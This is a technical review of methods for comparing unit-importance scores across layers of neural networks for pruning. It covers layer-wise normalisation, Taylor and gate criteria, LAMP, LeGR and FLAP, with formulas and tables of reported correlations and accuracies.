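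Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, used a loss term to penalise or reward selectivity during training instead of ablating units. In an 18-layer ResNet, a penalty that lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. A network evidently doesn't need all the selectivity it normally learns. But the penalty changes every unit at once, so this experiment can't show whether the selective units in an ordinary network matter more than others in their layer.

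### Redundant and jointly informative units

Even within a layer, scores for single units can be misleading. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two units with identical outputs and high mutual information with the class. Both score highly, although the network could do without either one if the other's outgoing weights were adjusted.

A unit can also matter even if it has no mutual information with the class on its own. Suppose there are two classes, and an image belongs to the first if exactly one of two units is active. If each unit is active half of the time, independently of the other, each has zero mutual information with the class, but together they determine it completely. Amjad and colleagues suspect such joint information, or synergy, in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with weight decay, where removing random units did less harm than removing those with low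 mutual information. They suspect redundancy in the second layer of the digit networks, because the units had high scores but many could be removed without harm.

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, measured both properties with the O-information. For $n$ variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ it is

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[H(Z_j) - H(Z_{-j})\right]$$

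where $H(Z)$ is the joint entropy and $Z_{-j}$ stands for all the variables except $Z_j$. Positive values indicate redundancy and negative values synergy. For two identical units that both match the class, $\Omega$ is 1 bit. For the pair that determines the class only jointly, it is −1 bit.

In 20 networks trained on digits, each with three hidden layers of 20 units, Clauw and colleagues found mostly redundancy in the first layer and mostly synergy in the last, which seems to contradict Amjad and colleagues. However, a layer of 20 units has less room for duplicates than one of 100. Clauw and colleagues also searched each layer for its most redundant and most synergistic groups, whereas Amjad and colleagues inferred redundancy from the effects of removing units. The disagreement doesn't affect the argument from Simpson's paradox, which requires only that removing second-layer units does less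 harm.

### Damage to single classes

Selective units may also look unimportant when importance is measured by overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single units from AlexNet (an early convolutional network) trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a drop of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

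In the fifth convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when ablated individually. The largest of 365 changes in class accuracy will often be sizeable by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also ablated random combinations of units. These ablations lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class by less than ablating single units did.

Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, in line with Morcos and colleagues, but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Since selectivity tends to increase with depth, ranking all units by damage to the worst-hit class instead of overall accuracy would probably move late layers up. However, Zhou and colleagues computed selectivity's correlation with each kind of damage over all the network's units together, so differences between layers may account for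 part of either correlation.

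## Dividing scores by a statistic of the layer

The simplest way to correct scores that are too high or too low throughout a layer is to divide them by a statistic of that layer's scores, such as their sum, before combining scores from different layers. This takes almost no computation. In a 2016 test, it raised one score's rank correlation with exact ablation from 0.14 to 0.73 but lowered the correlation for some other scores.

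### Five formulas

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores of the $n$ units in a layer, with mean $\bar s$, and let $r_i$ be the number of units in the layer that score no higher than unit $i$.

| Normalisation | Rescaled score of unit $i$ | What it makes equal in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | $s_i \,/\, \sum_j \lvert s_j\rvert$ | The sum of the absolute scores (1) |
| ℓ2 | $s_i \,/\, \sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2}$ | The sum of the squared scores (1) |
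| Min-max | $(s_i - \min_j s_j) \,/\, (\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j)$ | The lowest score (0) and the highest (1) |
| z-score | $(s_i - \bar s) \,/\, \sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_j (s_j-\bar s)^2}$ | The mean (0) and the standard deviation (1) |
| Within-layer rank | $r_i / n$ | The whole distribution, apart from the number of units |

All of these methods preserve the order of units within a layer, so they only change how units rank against those in other layers. They differ in which distortions they remove. If every score in a layer is ten times too large, all of them correct the error. If every score is 0.5 too high, only min-max, the z-score and the rank correct it. If a layer's scores are the squares of what they should be, only the rank is unaffected.

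Suppose layer A has three units with scores 8, 4 and 1, and layer B has three with scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Unit | Raw | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Min-max | z-score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 1 | 1.28 | 1 |
| A2 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −0.12 | 0.67 |
| A3 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0 | −1.16 | 0.33 |
| B1 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.39 | 1 |
| B2 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.20 | −0.46 | 0.67 |
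| B3 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.93 | 0.33 |

If the raw scores are true increases in loss, normalising them does harm. ℓ1, ℓ2 and the z-score all rank A3 last, although removing it increases the loss more than removing any unit in B. The z-score also ranks B1 first, although removing A1 increases the loss ten times as much. Suppose we prune the two lowest-scoring units and their effects on the loss add up. Using the raw scores, we prune B2 and B3, which raises the loss by 0.7. Using any normalisation in the table, we prune A3 and B3, which raises it by 1.3.

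Now suppose that the scores in layer A are ten times too large, so the true increases are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. A3 should then rank last, and removing A3 and B3 gives a total increase of 0.4, the smallest possible. The raw scores still select B2 and B3, for a total increase of 0.7. Whether to normalise depends on where the factor of ten came from, which we can't determine from the scores because they are the same in both cases.

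In general, suppose that each score in layer $l$ is the true effect $e_i$ times an unknown factor $c_l$. ℓ2 normalisation then gives

$$\hat s_i = \frac{c_l\, e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c_l\, e_j)^2}} = \frac{e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

Like division by the layer's average, this division cancels both the unwanted factor and the layer's overall influence. The resulting scores rank units correctly across layers if the sum of the squared effects is the same in every layer. If it isn't, normalising replaces one layer-dependent factor with another, and the ranking improves only if the new factor varies less between layers.

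A single extreme unit can also lower the normalised scores of the other units in its layer. If A1 scored 80 instead of 8, A2's normalised score would fall from 0.44 to 0.05 under ℓ2 and from 0.43 to 0.04 under min-max, even though A2's raw score was unchanged. Ranks don't have this problem, but A1 and B1 get the same rank however much their effects differ.

### The effect of width

If all $n$ units in a layer have the same score, each gets $1/n$ under ℓ1 and $1/\sqrt n$ under ℓ2. In VGG-16, a map in a layer of 64 would get 0.0156 under ℓ1 and one in a layer of 512 would get 0.0020, a ratio of 8. Under ℓ2 the values are 0.125 and 0.044, a ratio of 2.8. Min-max and the z-score are undefined when all the scores are equal, because they divide by zero.

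Whether this is a flaw depends on the network. If removing any map in either layer raises the loss by the same amount, both normalisations wrongly cause the wide layer to be pruned first. If the two layers have the same total effect on the loss, divided equally among their maps, ℓ1 gives the right ratio between the scores, while ℓ2 gives the right order but understates the difference. Dividing by the layer's average instead of its sum would give every map a score of 1 in both cases.

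The dependence on width has a useful side effect in pruning. Suppose we repeatedly remove the lowest-scoring unit and recompute the normalised scores. A layer's last remaining unit has a score of 1 under both ℓ1 and ℓ2. In a layer with $k$ units left, the lowest score is at most $1/k$ under ℓ1 and $1/\sqrt k$ under ℓ2, so any layer with two or more units contains one that scores lower than 1. Pruning therefore can't empty one layer while another still has two or more units, which can happen with raw scores.

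### Exact ablation in VGG-16

The main evidence on whether normalising helps comes from a 2016 paper by Molchanov and colleagues. They took VGG-16, pretrained on general images, and trained it further on nearly 6,000 photographs to recognise 200 bird species. It reached 72.2% accuracy on test images. They then removed each of its 4,224 feature maps in turn and recorded the change in loss on the training images. Since the intact network's training loss was only 0.0046, removing a map could lower the loss by at most that much but could raise it by any amount. In the first and last layers, the two they plotted in detail, removing a map had almost no effect for many maps and a large effect for a few.

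In the exact ablation ranking, the median map was less important in deeper layers. Layers followed by max-pooling, which halves the width and height of the maps, tended to be more important than the others. But every layer had some maps near the top of the ranking and some near the bottom, which is partly why Molchanov and colleagues spread pruning across all layers. The overlap between layers is a good reason not to prune one whole layer before starting on the next, but it doesn't show that the layers have equal influence, and the trend with depth suggests that they don't.

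They also pruned the network by the exact ranking, without retraining or remeasuring. Accuracy held up better when they started with the maps whose removal changed the loss least in absolute value than when they started with those whose removal lowered the loss most. Apparently, several removals that each lower the loss can together reduce accuracy. They therefore used absolute changes as the standard for judging scores that take less computation.

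"Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference" introduces the Taylor criterion, which takes little compute and scores a unit by its activation $h$ times the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $h$. The main alternative was Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun and colleagues proposed in 1990 for pruning individual weights. It ranks by the second-order term that the Taylor criterion leaves out, $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2\,\partial^2 L/\partial h^2$, and drops the first-order term because the average gradient is close to zero after training. The Taylor criterion avoids this problem by taking the absolute value of the first-order term on each example before averaging. If that term is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$.

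Second derivatives take more computation. Molchanov and colleagues estimated them with random vectors $v$ whose entries are 1 or −1. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, entry $i$ of $v$ times entry $i$ of $Hv$ equals $H_{ii}$ plus terms of the form $v_i v_j H_{ij}$ with $j \neq i$, and these terms average to zero over many random vectors. In their implementation, scoring the maps this way took 30 times as long as the Taylor criterion, though the original method should take only about 50% longer.

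The table gives Spearman's correlation between the exact ranking and each of seven scores that take little computation. The first column of numbers gives the average correlation over the 13 convolutional layers, and the others give the correlation when all 4,224 maps are ranked together.

| Score | Within layers | All layers, raw | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor (gradient times activation) | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
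| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Average activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Standard deviation of the activation | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of activations above zero | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Mutual information with the class | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Average squared weight | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

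The Taylor criterion is the best score within layers, but the worst across them unless it is normalised. Optimal Brain Damage is the best unnormalised score across layers, and no normalisation improves it. Min-max normalisation does worse than ℓ1 and ℓ2 for every score, and worse than no normalisation for four of the seven. The difference between ℓ1 and ℓ2 is small in most rows. Molchanov and colleagues chose ℓ2 because it gave the highest correlation, but 0.73 against 0.71 in one network is a weak reason to prefer it.

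In Amjad and colleagues' digit networks, ranking all units together reversed the relation for mutual information. In VGG-16, however, mutual information is slightly better across layers than within them, even without normalisation. Merging layers therefore risks Simpson's paradox but doesn't always cause it.

Part of ℓ2's success may be luck. The early layers of VGG-16 are narrow, so ℓ2 tends to give their maps higher scores, and the exact ranking also puts early maps higher. In a network with wide early layers, the same formula would rank the early maps lower. Molchanov and colleagues did not try dividing by the root mean square of the scores, which would remove the effect of width and show how much of the 0.73 depends on this coincidence.

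### The same test on other networks

Molchanov and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more combinations of network and data. ImageNet was the only one in which the network classified the images it was originally trained on.

| Network and images | Taylor, raw | Taylor, ℓ2 | Squared weight, raw | Squared weight, ℓ2 | Optimal Brain Damage, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
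| VGG-16, flowers | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

ℓ2 normalisation improved the Taylor criterion in all five cases and made the squared weights worse in all five. On ImageNet, the raw squared weights, which require no data at all, predicted the effects of ablation better than the normalised Taylor criterion did. Their correlation across layers (0.67) was also higher than their average within layers (0.57), so the differences between layers in weight size carried real information about importance. Normalising threw much of it away.

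Weight sizes tend to differ systematically between layers. In *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) explain that the usual random initialisation gives larger layers smaller weights, and that training doesn't erase the difference. In a trained ResNet-18, the weights of the first convolutional layer ranged from −1.07 to 0.90 and those of the 17th from −0.15 to 0.19. Squared weights therefore favour early layers, and exact ablation also favours them in the bird network. But the weights of early layers are large because of the initialisation, so this agreement may not hold in networks initialised differently.

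Unlike the average squared weight, the length of a unit's weight vector tends to grow with the number of weights. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, found that the weights in a trained convolutional layer are roughly normally distributed around zero. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$ and each unit has $d$ weights, the length is about $\sigma\sqrt d$ on average, with a standard deviation of about $0.71\sigma$. A unit in the first convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 27 weights, and one in the last has 4,608. If $\sigma$ were the same in both layers, the last layer's weight vectors would be about 13 times as long.

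The formula also shows why normalising can't help much with such a score. In the last layer, the lengths would vary by only about 1% around their average, so after ℓ2 normalisation every unit in a layer of $n$ would have a score close to $1/\sqrt n$. The merged ranking would then depend mostly on the widths of the layers instead of the number and spread of the weights, neither of which reflects what the units do.

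Molchanov and colleagues also tried making scores differ between layers on purpose, because a map in an early layer takes more computation. They subtracted a penalty from each normalised score, equal to 0.001 times the number of arithmetic operations the map requires, in millions. The penalty is 0.058 in the second layer of VGG-16 and 0.002 in the last. The second layer has 64 maps, so a typical normalised score there is 0.125, and the penalty removes almost half of it. This gave the best accuracy for a given amount of computation on the bird dataset, but the resulting ranking no longer depends on importance alone.

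### Why an estimate of the change in loss needed rescaling

The Taylor criterion's raw score of 0.14 is puzzling, because the criterion estimates the change in loss from removing a map, and changes in loss are already on a common scale. The estimates evidently work well within layers, so they must be off by a different factor in each layer.

The likely cause is an average in the formula. A feature map has one activation $z_m$ at each of its $M$ positions. Removing the map sets all of them to zero, so the first-order change in loss is a sum over positions. Molchanov and colleagues used the average:

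$$\text{change in loss} \approx -\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_m}, \qquad \text{score} = \left|\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_m}\right|$$

The score is the size of the estimated change divided by $M$. Within a layer, $M$ is the same for every map, so dividing by it doesn't affect their order, but it does affect how they compare with maps in other layers. With input images of 224 by 224 pixels, the maps in VGG-16's first convolutional layer have 224², or 50,176, positions, while those in its last have 14², or 196. If removing either of two maps raises the loss by 0.001, and the estimated changes are exact, the map in the first layer gets a score of about 0.00000002 and the one in the last layer gets about 0.000005, which is 256 times as high. ℓ1 and ℓ2 normalisation cancel $M$ along with every other factor that is constant within a layer.

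This explanation is an inference from the formula, since Molchanov and colleagues say only that the scale of some raw scores varies with depth. The AlexNet results mostly fit it. AlexNet's first maps have 55² positions and its last have 13², a ratio of only 18, and the raw Taylor criterion did better on birds and flowers in AlexNet (0.37) than in VGG-16 (0.14 and 0.02). But it scored only 0.11 on ImageNet in AlexNet, so $M$ can't be the only cause.

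An appendix to the 2016 paper reports that without normalisation, "Taylor ranks first layers higher". This could mean that the Taylor score rates the first layers as more important, which would count against the explanation, because dividing by $M$ lowers their scores. It could also mean that their maps have higher rank numbers and are therefore rated less important, since rank 1 is the most important in this paper. The correlations favour the second reading. Exact ablation rates the early layers of VGG-16 as more important, so a score that did the same and also ranked maps well within layers should have had a fairly high correlation overall. A correlation of 0.14 makes more sense if the score ordered the layers roughly in reverse.

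Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, built 396 scores by combining four choices: whether to use weights or activations, what to compute from each value, how to combine the values for a unit, and what to divide by. They tried dividing by the number of values, by the layer's ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, and by the number of weights removed, and they also tried not dividing. For each of five networks trained on small images, they looked for the score that let them remove the most weights while losing at most 1% in accuracy.

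| Network | Best score uses | Divided by | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Weights | ℓ2 norm of the layer | 88.1% |
| "CIFAR10" | Activations | Nothing | 39.5% |
| NIN | Activations | Number of weights removed | 51.7% |
| AlexNet | Weights | ℓ2 norm of the layer | 90.8% |
| SqueezeNet | Activations | Nothing | 94.6% |

In "CIFAR10" and SqueezeNet, the best score sums an estimate of the change in loss over all positions of a map and then squares the sum. This is the Taylor estimate with a second-order term and without the division by $M$, and it worked best without normalisation. In AlexNet, where ℓ2 normalisation worked best, the best score squares the estimate for each weight and then adds the squares, so it doesn't estimate the effect of removing the whole unit.

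These results are suggestive at most. The best of the 396 candidates came first partly by chance, and Persand and colleagues measured how much they could remove, with retraining along the way, instead of comparing the scores with exact ablation. They conclude that the best way to scale a score seems to depend on the network. For scores based only on the sum of squared weights, always using the layer's ℓ2 norm did not reduce the share of weights removed in NIN, but reduced it from 34.6% to 20.2% in "CIFAR10".

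### A score without the average

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) dropped the normalisation in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*. They criticised the earlier method for assuming that all layers are equally important, and reported that it fails in networks with skip (residual) connections.

Their new score attaches a gate to each unit, a number $g$ that multiplies the unit's whole output. With $g = 1$ the network is unchanged, and with $g = 0$ the unit is gone. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate is

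$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial g}\right|_{g=1} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_m}$$

This is the sum over positions, without the $1/M$. The score is its square, and they compared it with the squared change in loss from removing the unit. Squaring doesn't affect a ranking by absolute size. If the gate comes straight after batch normalisation, whose trained scale and shift are $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the derivative equals $\gamma\,\partial L/\partial\gamma + \beta\,\partial L/\partial\beta$. Training already computes both gradients, so the activations don't need to be stored.

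They tested the score on three ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, VGG11-BN (a smaller relative of VGG-16 with batch normalisation) and DenseNet-201, whose layers also take input from many earlier layers. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the score and exact ablation, first computed within each layer and averaged, then computed across all layers together.

| Network | Gate: within | Gate: across | 2016 score: within | 2016 score: across | Weight size: within | Weight size: across |
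|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The gate score's correlation across layers was above 93% in all three networks, without any rescaling or a separate test of how sensitive each layer is to pruning. This is much better than any normalised score achieved in 2016, though the networks were different. Like the older score, the 2019 score squares values that average to nearly zero, but it does not divide by $M$. This supports the idea that the division was the main problem.

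The 2016 score's 0.97 on VGG11-BN is hard to explain. Map sizes vary as much in this network as in VGG-16, so dividing by $M$ should have spoiled the merged ranking here too. The result makes sense if Molchanov and colleagues applied the old ℓ2 normalisation in this comparison, but they don't say whether they did. This also makes the low values for the other two networks hard to interpret. If the scores were normalised, the low values would show that assuming equal layers fails in a ResNet, which is plausible, since Zhang, Bengio and Singer could reset most ResNet blocks to their starting weights without much harm. Otherwise, the low values might just show the effect of $M$ again.

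The 2016 score averaged only 0.58 within the layers of VGG11-BN, so its 0.97 across layers mostly reflects differences between layers and is little help in choosing between units in the same layer.

A good rank correlation doesn't mean that the ratios are right either. For VGG11-BN, the order across layers was almost perfect, but Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was only 0.80. It was 0.93 for ResNet-101 and 0.97 for DenseNet-201.

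The exact effects depend on the images used to measure them. Molchanov and colleagues measured them on training images and again on test images, and the two sets of effects had a correlation of about 0.96, so there would be little point in trying to improve on the 0.97 for ResNet-101.

### A failure that rescaling cannot repair

Where the gate is placed strongly affects how well the score matches exact ablation. Molchanov and colleagues tested this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where each block contains two convolutions with batch normalisation between them. Moving the gate for the first convolution in each block from after batch normalisation to before it lowered the score's correlation with exact ablation from 0.955 to 0.275 within those layers, and from 0.924 to 0.295 over the whole network. For the second convolution, whose gate stayed in the same place, the correlation was 0.811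 both times.

The reason is probably the same as for LayerNorm. During training, batch normalisation divides each map by its own standard deviation over the current batch of images. Lowering a gate before the normalisation from 1 to 0.9 shrinks the map by a tenth, but the normalisation then restores its size. The derivative with respect to the gate is therefore close to zero for every unit, important or not, even though setting the gate to 0 removes the map.

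ℓ2 normalisation would enlarge these tiny derivatives, but it could not restore the order of the units within a layer. So before normalising a score, it makes sense to check how well it does within layers. If the correlation is high there and low across layers, as with the Taylor criterion in VGG-16, the fault is in the scale. If it is low in both, the score itself is at fault.

### Pruning weights and extracting circuits

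Other researchers have applied layer statistics to parts of a network smaller than a unit, with mixed results. Vandersmissen and Oramas studied lottery tickets, which are small sets of a network's weights that can be trained to nearly the accuracy of the full network. To find one, they trained the network, removed the 20% of weights with the lowest scores, reset the rest to their values early in training, and repeated the process. For the scores, they compared raw weight size with several normalised versions. Their ℓ2 score is a weight's square divided by the sum of the squares in its layer. It is close to the LAMP score, which other researchers derived from the error caused by removing a weight. The table shows the accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

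| Weights removed | Raw size | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.48% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| 99.62% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 91.5% | 91.8% |
| 99.88% | 51.5% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 34.0% |
| 99.96% | 10.0% | 41.0% | 29.5% | 14.4% |

Normalising made almost no difference until fewer than one weight in 250 remained. After that, pruning by raw size led to layer collapse, in which some layer loses all its weights and the input is cut off from the output. This leaves accuracy at 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. Normalising by the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm delayed the collapse, as expected, because it protects layers with few weights left.

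Min-max has the opposite effect on small layers. It rescales the lowest score in every layer to exactly 0, so every round of pruning removes at least one weight from every layer, including those with few left. In a ResNet-20 with 99.62% of its weights removed, min-max gave an accuracy of 50.2%, compared with about 63% for the other three methods.

This experiment provides little evidence about which weights matter most, because the networks reached similar accuracy after training even though the scores selected quite different sets of weights. Training can evidently make up for a poor ranking. Molchanov and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet in 2016. When they pruned AlexNet with little retraining between steps, their Taylor criterion beat random removal by only 1 to 10 percentage points at the same number of maps.

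Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, wanted to find the circuit, or part of an image classifier, that computes one particular feature map. They scored each kernel, the block of weights that connects one map to one map in the next layer, by its gradient times activation with respect to that feature. They then kept only the highest-scoring kernels and, without retraining, measured how closely the circuit's activations on 2,000 images followed the original ones.

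Min-max normalisation within layers made the match better for some features and worse for others. In a version of AlexNet, circuits based on raw scores kept almost all the kernels in the first layer, while those based on normalised scores kept 35% to 60%. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that uneven scores may be right if the feature depends more on some layers, and wrong if they come from gradients that grow or shrink as they pass back through the network. Either could be true for a given feature, which would explain the mixed results.

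Their score also averages over positions, so it should be biased against the first layer, but that layer still ranked highest. The factor of $1/M$ lowers a layer's scores relative to the estimated effects, but other differences between layers can easily outweigh it. If the first layer has few kernels and everything later depends on them, their effects may be large enough to rank highest even after the division.

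### Standardised scores in language models

FLAP, a method that An and colleagues proposed in 2023 for pruning large language models without retraining, uses the z-score. It replaces a removed unit's activation with its average, so the change in the layer's output is the unit's deviation from that average times its outgoing weights $w$. The expected squared length of this change is

$$\mathrm{Var}(h)\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

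FLAP scores units by this quantity and standardises the scores within each layer before merging them. The raw score measures the error in the layer's own output, whose size can differ greatly between layers, so some rescaling is necessary.

The z-score is a drastic way to do it, though, because the number of units pruned from a layer then depends only on the shape of its score distribution. In the example of layers A and B, removing every unit with a z-score below −0.2 takes one unit from A and two from B, and would still do so if every effect in A were a thousand times smaller. The z-score therefore can't reflect whether late layers contribute more or less to the output than early ones.

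Another approach is to change the network to suit the score. In *Meta Pruning via Graph Metanetworks*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025) train a second network that takes a classifier's weights as input and adjusts them so that pruning by weight size does less damage. They then prune by a form of ℓ2 norm computed over all the weights that must be removed together, and report better accuracy after pruning and retraining than almost all earlier methods on three standard tasks. This avoids the problem of comparing layers if the only goal is a smaller network. It doesn't show which units matter in the original network, because the scores are computed on the altered one.

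## Corrections between layers that are derived or learned

Dividing scores by a layer's norm assumes the layers are equal. LAMP instead derives a correction from how strongly errors in each layer affect the output, while LeGR prunes the network many times to learn which correction gives the best accuracy. Both methods start from the size of the weights and preserve the ranking within each layer.

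### LAMP's score for weights

Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-Adaptive Sparsity for the Magnitude-Based Pruning*, proposed LAMP as a score for single weights. If we sort the weights of a layer from the smallest in absolute size, $w_1$, to the largest, $w_n$, the score of $w_u$ is

$$\text{score}(w_u) = \frac{w_u^2}{\sum_{v \ge u} w_v^2}$$

The sum covers the weight itself and the larger weights in its layer, but not the smaller ones. A layer with the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 has these scores:

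| Weight | Square | Sum of squares from this weight up | LAMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 4 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 9 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

Multiplying all four weights by ten leaves the scores unchanged. The largest weight in any layer has only its own square in the denominator, so it scores 1, the highest possible value. LAMP prunes these weights last, so every layer keeps at least one connection.

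Lee and colleagues derive the score for fully connected ReLU layers without biases. Suppose we prune only layer $i$, which changes its weight matrix from $W_i$ to $\tilde W_i$ and the network's output from $f(x)$ to $\tilde f(x)$. A matrix can lengthen a vector by at most its Frobenius norm $\lVert W\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, and it maps zero to zero. For any input of length at most 1, it follows that

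$$\lVert f(x)-\tilde f(x)\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert W_i-\tilde W_i\rVert_F}{\lVert W_i\rVert_F}\,\prod_j \lVert W_j\rVert_F$$

The product runs over all layers, so it is the same whichever layer we prune. If we remove a single weight $w$, the numerator is $|w|$, so the comparison between layers depends only on $|w|/\lVert W_i\rVert_F$. The square of this ratio is the weight's share of its layer's sum of squared weights. We would have to recompute these shares after each removal. But when a weight is the smallest left in its layer, the sum includes only that weight and the larger ones. The LAMP score is the weight's share at that point, so we can calculate all the scores once, before pruning.

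The bound is for the worst possible input, so the actual change may be far smaller. The ratio also has an average-case justification. If a layer's inputs are independent, average zero and have equal variance, then the mean squared change in the layer's output from removing $w$, divided by the output's mean square, is exactly $w^2/\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2$. LAMP therefore approximates the relative error in the layer's output. Comparing LAMP scores across layers still requires the strong assumption that equal relative errors in two layers do equal damage to the final output.

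The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after repeated pruning and retraining. The Erdős–Rényi rule uses only a layer's dimensions to set its share of the remaining weights.

| Network | Weights left | Raw size | Equal share per layer | Erdős–Rényi rule | LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.15% | 81.6% | 55.7% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 1.44% | 76.3% | 64.2% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.15% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 51.3% | 86.8% |

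Lee and colleagues write that LAMP consistently outperforms the alternatives, but in ResNet-20 it only matches the Erdős–Rényi rule. In a small transformer with 3.52% of its weights left, pruning by LAMP gave a perplexity of 91.2, compared with 92.3 for pruning by raw weight size. They suspect the gain is small because transformer layers have similar widths. If so, much of LAMP's advantage elsewhere comes from how it treats layers of different sizes.

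### From weights to units

If all the weights in a layer are about equally large, the $k$-th largest has a LAMP score of about $1/k$. A cutoff of 0.01 then keeps about 100 weights, whether the layer has a thousand or a million. Lee and colleagues observed this tendency in VGG-16, where heavily pruned layers kept similar numbers of weights.

The bound also applies to whole units. Removing a unit sets all its incoming weights to zero, so the numerator becomes the length of its weight vector. A version of LAMP for units would score each unit by dividing the squared length of its weight vector by the sum of the squared lengths of all weight vectors in the layer that are at least as long. Pruning by this score would keep at least one unit in every layer, and rescaling a whole layer would not change its scores.

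But this version uses only incoming weights, so it fails the rescaling test for a single ReLU unit. The lengths may also be too similar to distinguish the units. If they are nearly equal, as Huang and colleagues' findings imply for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the scores are again close to $1/k$. Pruning would then leave about the same number of units in every such layer, regardless of what the units do.

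Other scores for units don't share LAMP's guarantee. *NIRVANA* (2025), which ranks the attention heads and MLP neurons of language models across all layers, needs a separate rule to keep at least one unit per layer.

### LeGR's scale and shift

Chin, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Model Compression via Learned Global Ranking*, wanted to produce image classifiers of several sizes from one ranking. Their method, LeGR, gives unit $i$ in layer $l$, with weight vector $\Theta_i$, the score

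$$I_i = \alpha_l\,\lVert\Theta_i\rVert^2 + \kappa_l$$

The scale $\alpha_l$ and the shift $\kappa_l$ are the same for every unit in the layer. The shift allows rankings that a scale alone can't produce. Suppose two units in layer 2 have squared lengths of 1 and 2, and two in layer 20 have 10 and 20. Adding a shift of 15 in layer 2 gives 16 and 17, which both fall between 10 and 20. No scale can do this, because the factor would have to be above 10 to raise 1 past 10 and below 10 to keep 2 under 20.

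LeGR finds the scales and shifts by an evolutionary search:

1. Starting from a scale of 1 and a shift of 0 in every layer, generate a pool of candidate corrections.
2. For each candidate, rank all units and remove the lowest until the network reaches the smallest size of interest, measured in arithmetic operations.
3. Retrain the pruned network for 200 steps and measure its accuracy on a tenth of the training images, set aside for this purpose.
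4. Take the best of a random sample of candidates, randomly change its values in some layers, test the result, and put it in the pool in place of the oldest candidate.

Chin and colleagues tested 400 candidates in LeGR's search, which takes 80,000 training steps. That is nearly four times the 21,120 steps they used to retrain one final network on CIFAR-100, but the search runs only once for all sizes. They made seven versions of ResNet-56 that required 20% to 80% of the original operations. Finding what to prune took about a seventh of the time needed by AMC, which uses reinforcement learning to choose how much to prune from each layer and has to repeat its search for each size. Including the final retraining, LeGR was two to three times as fast as earlier methods.

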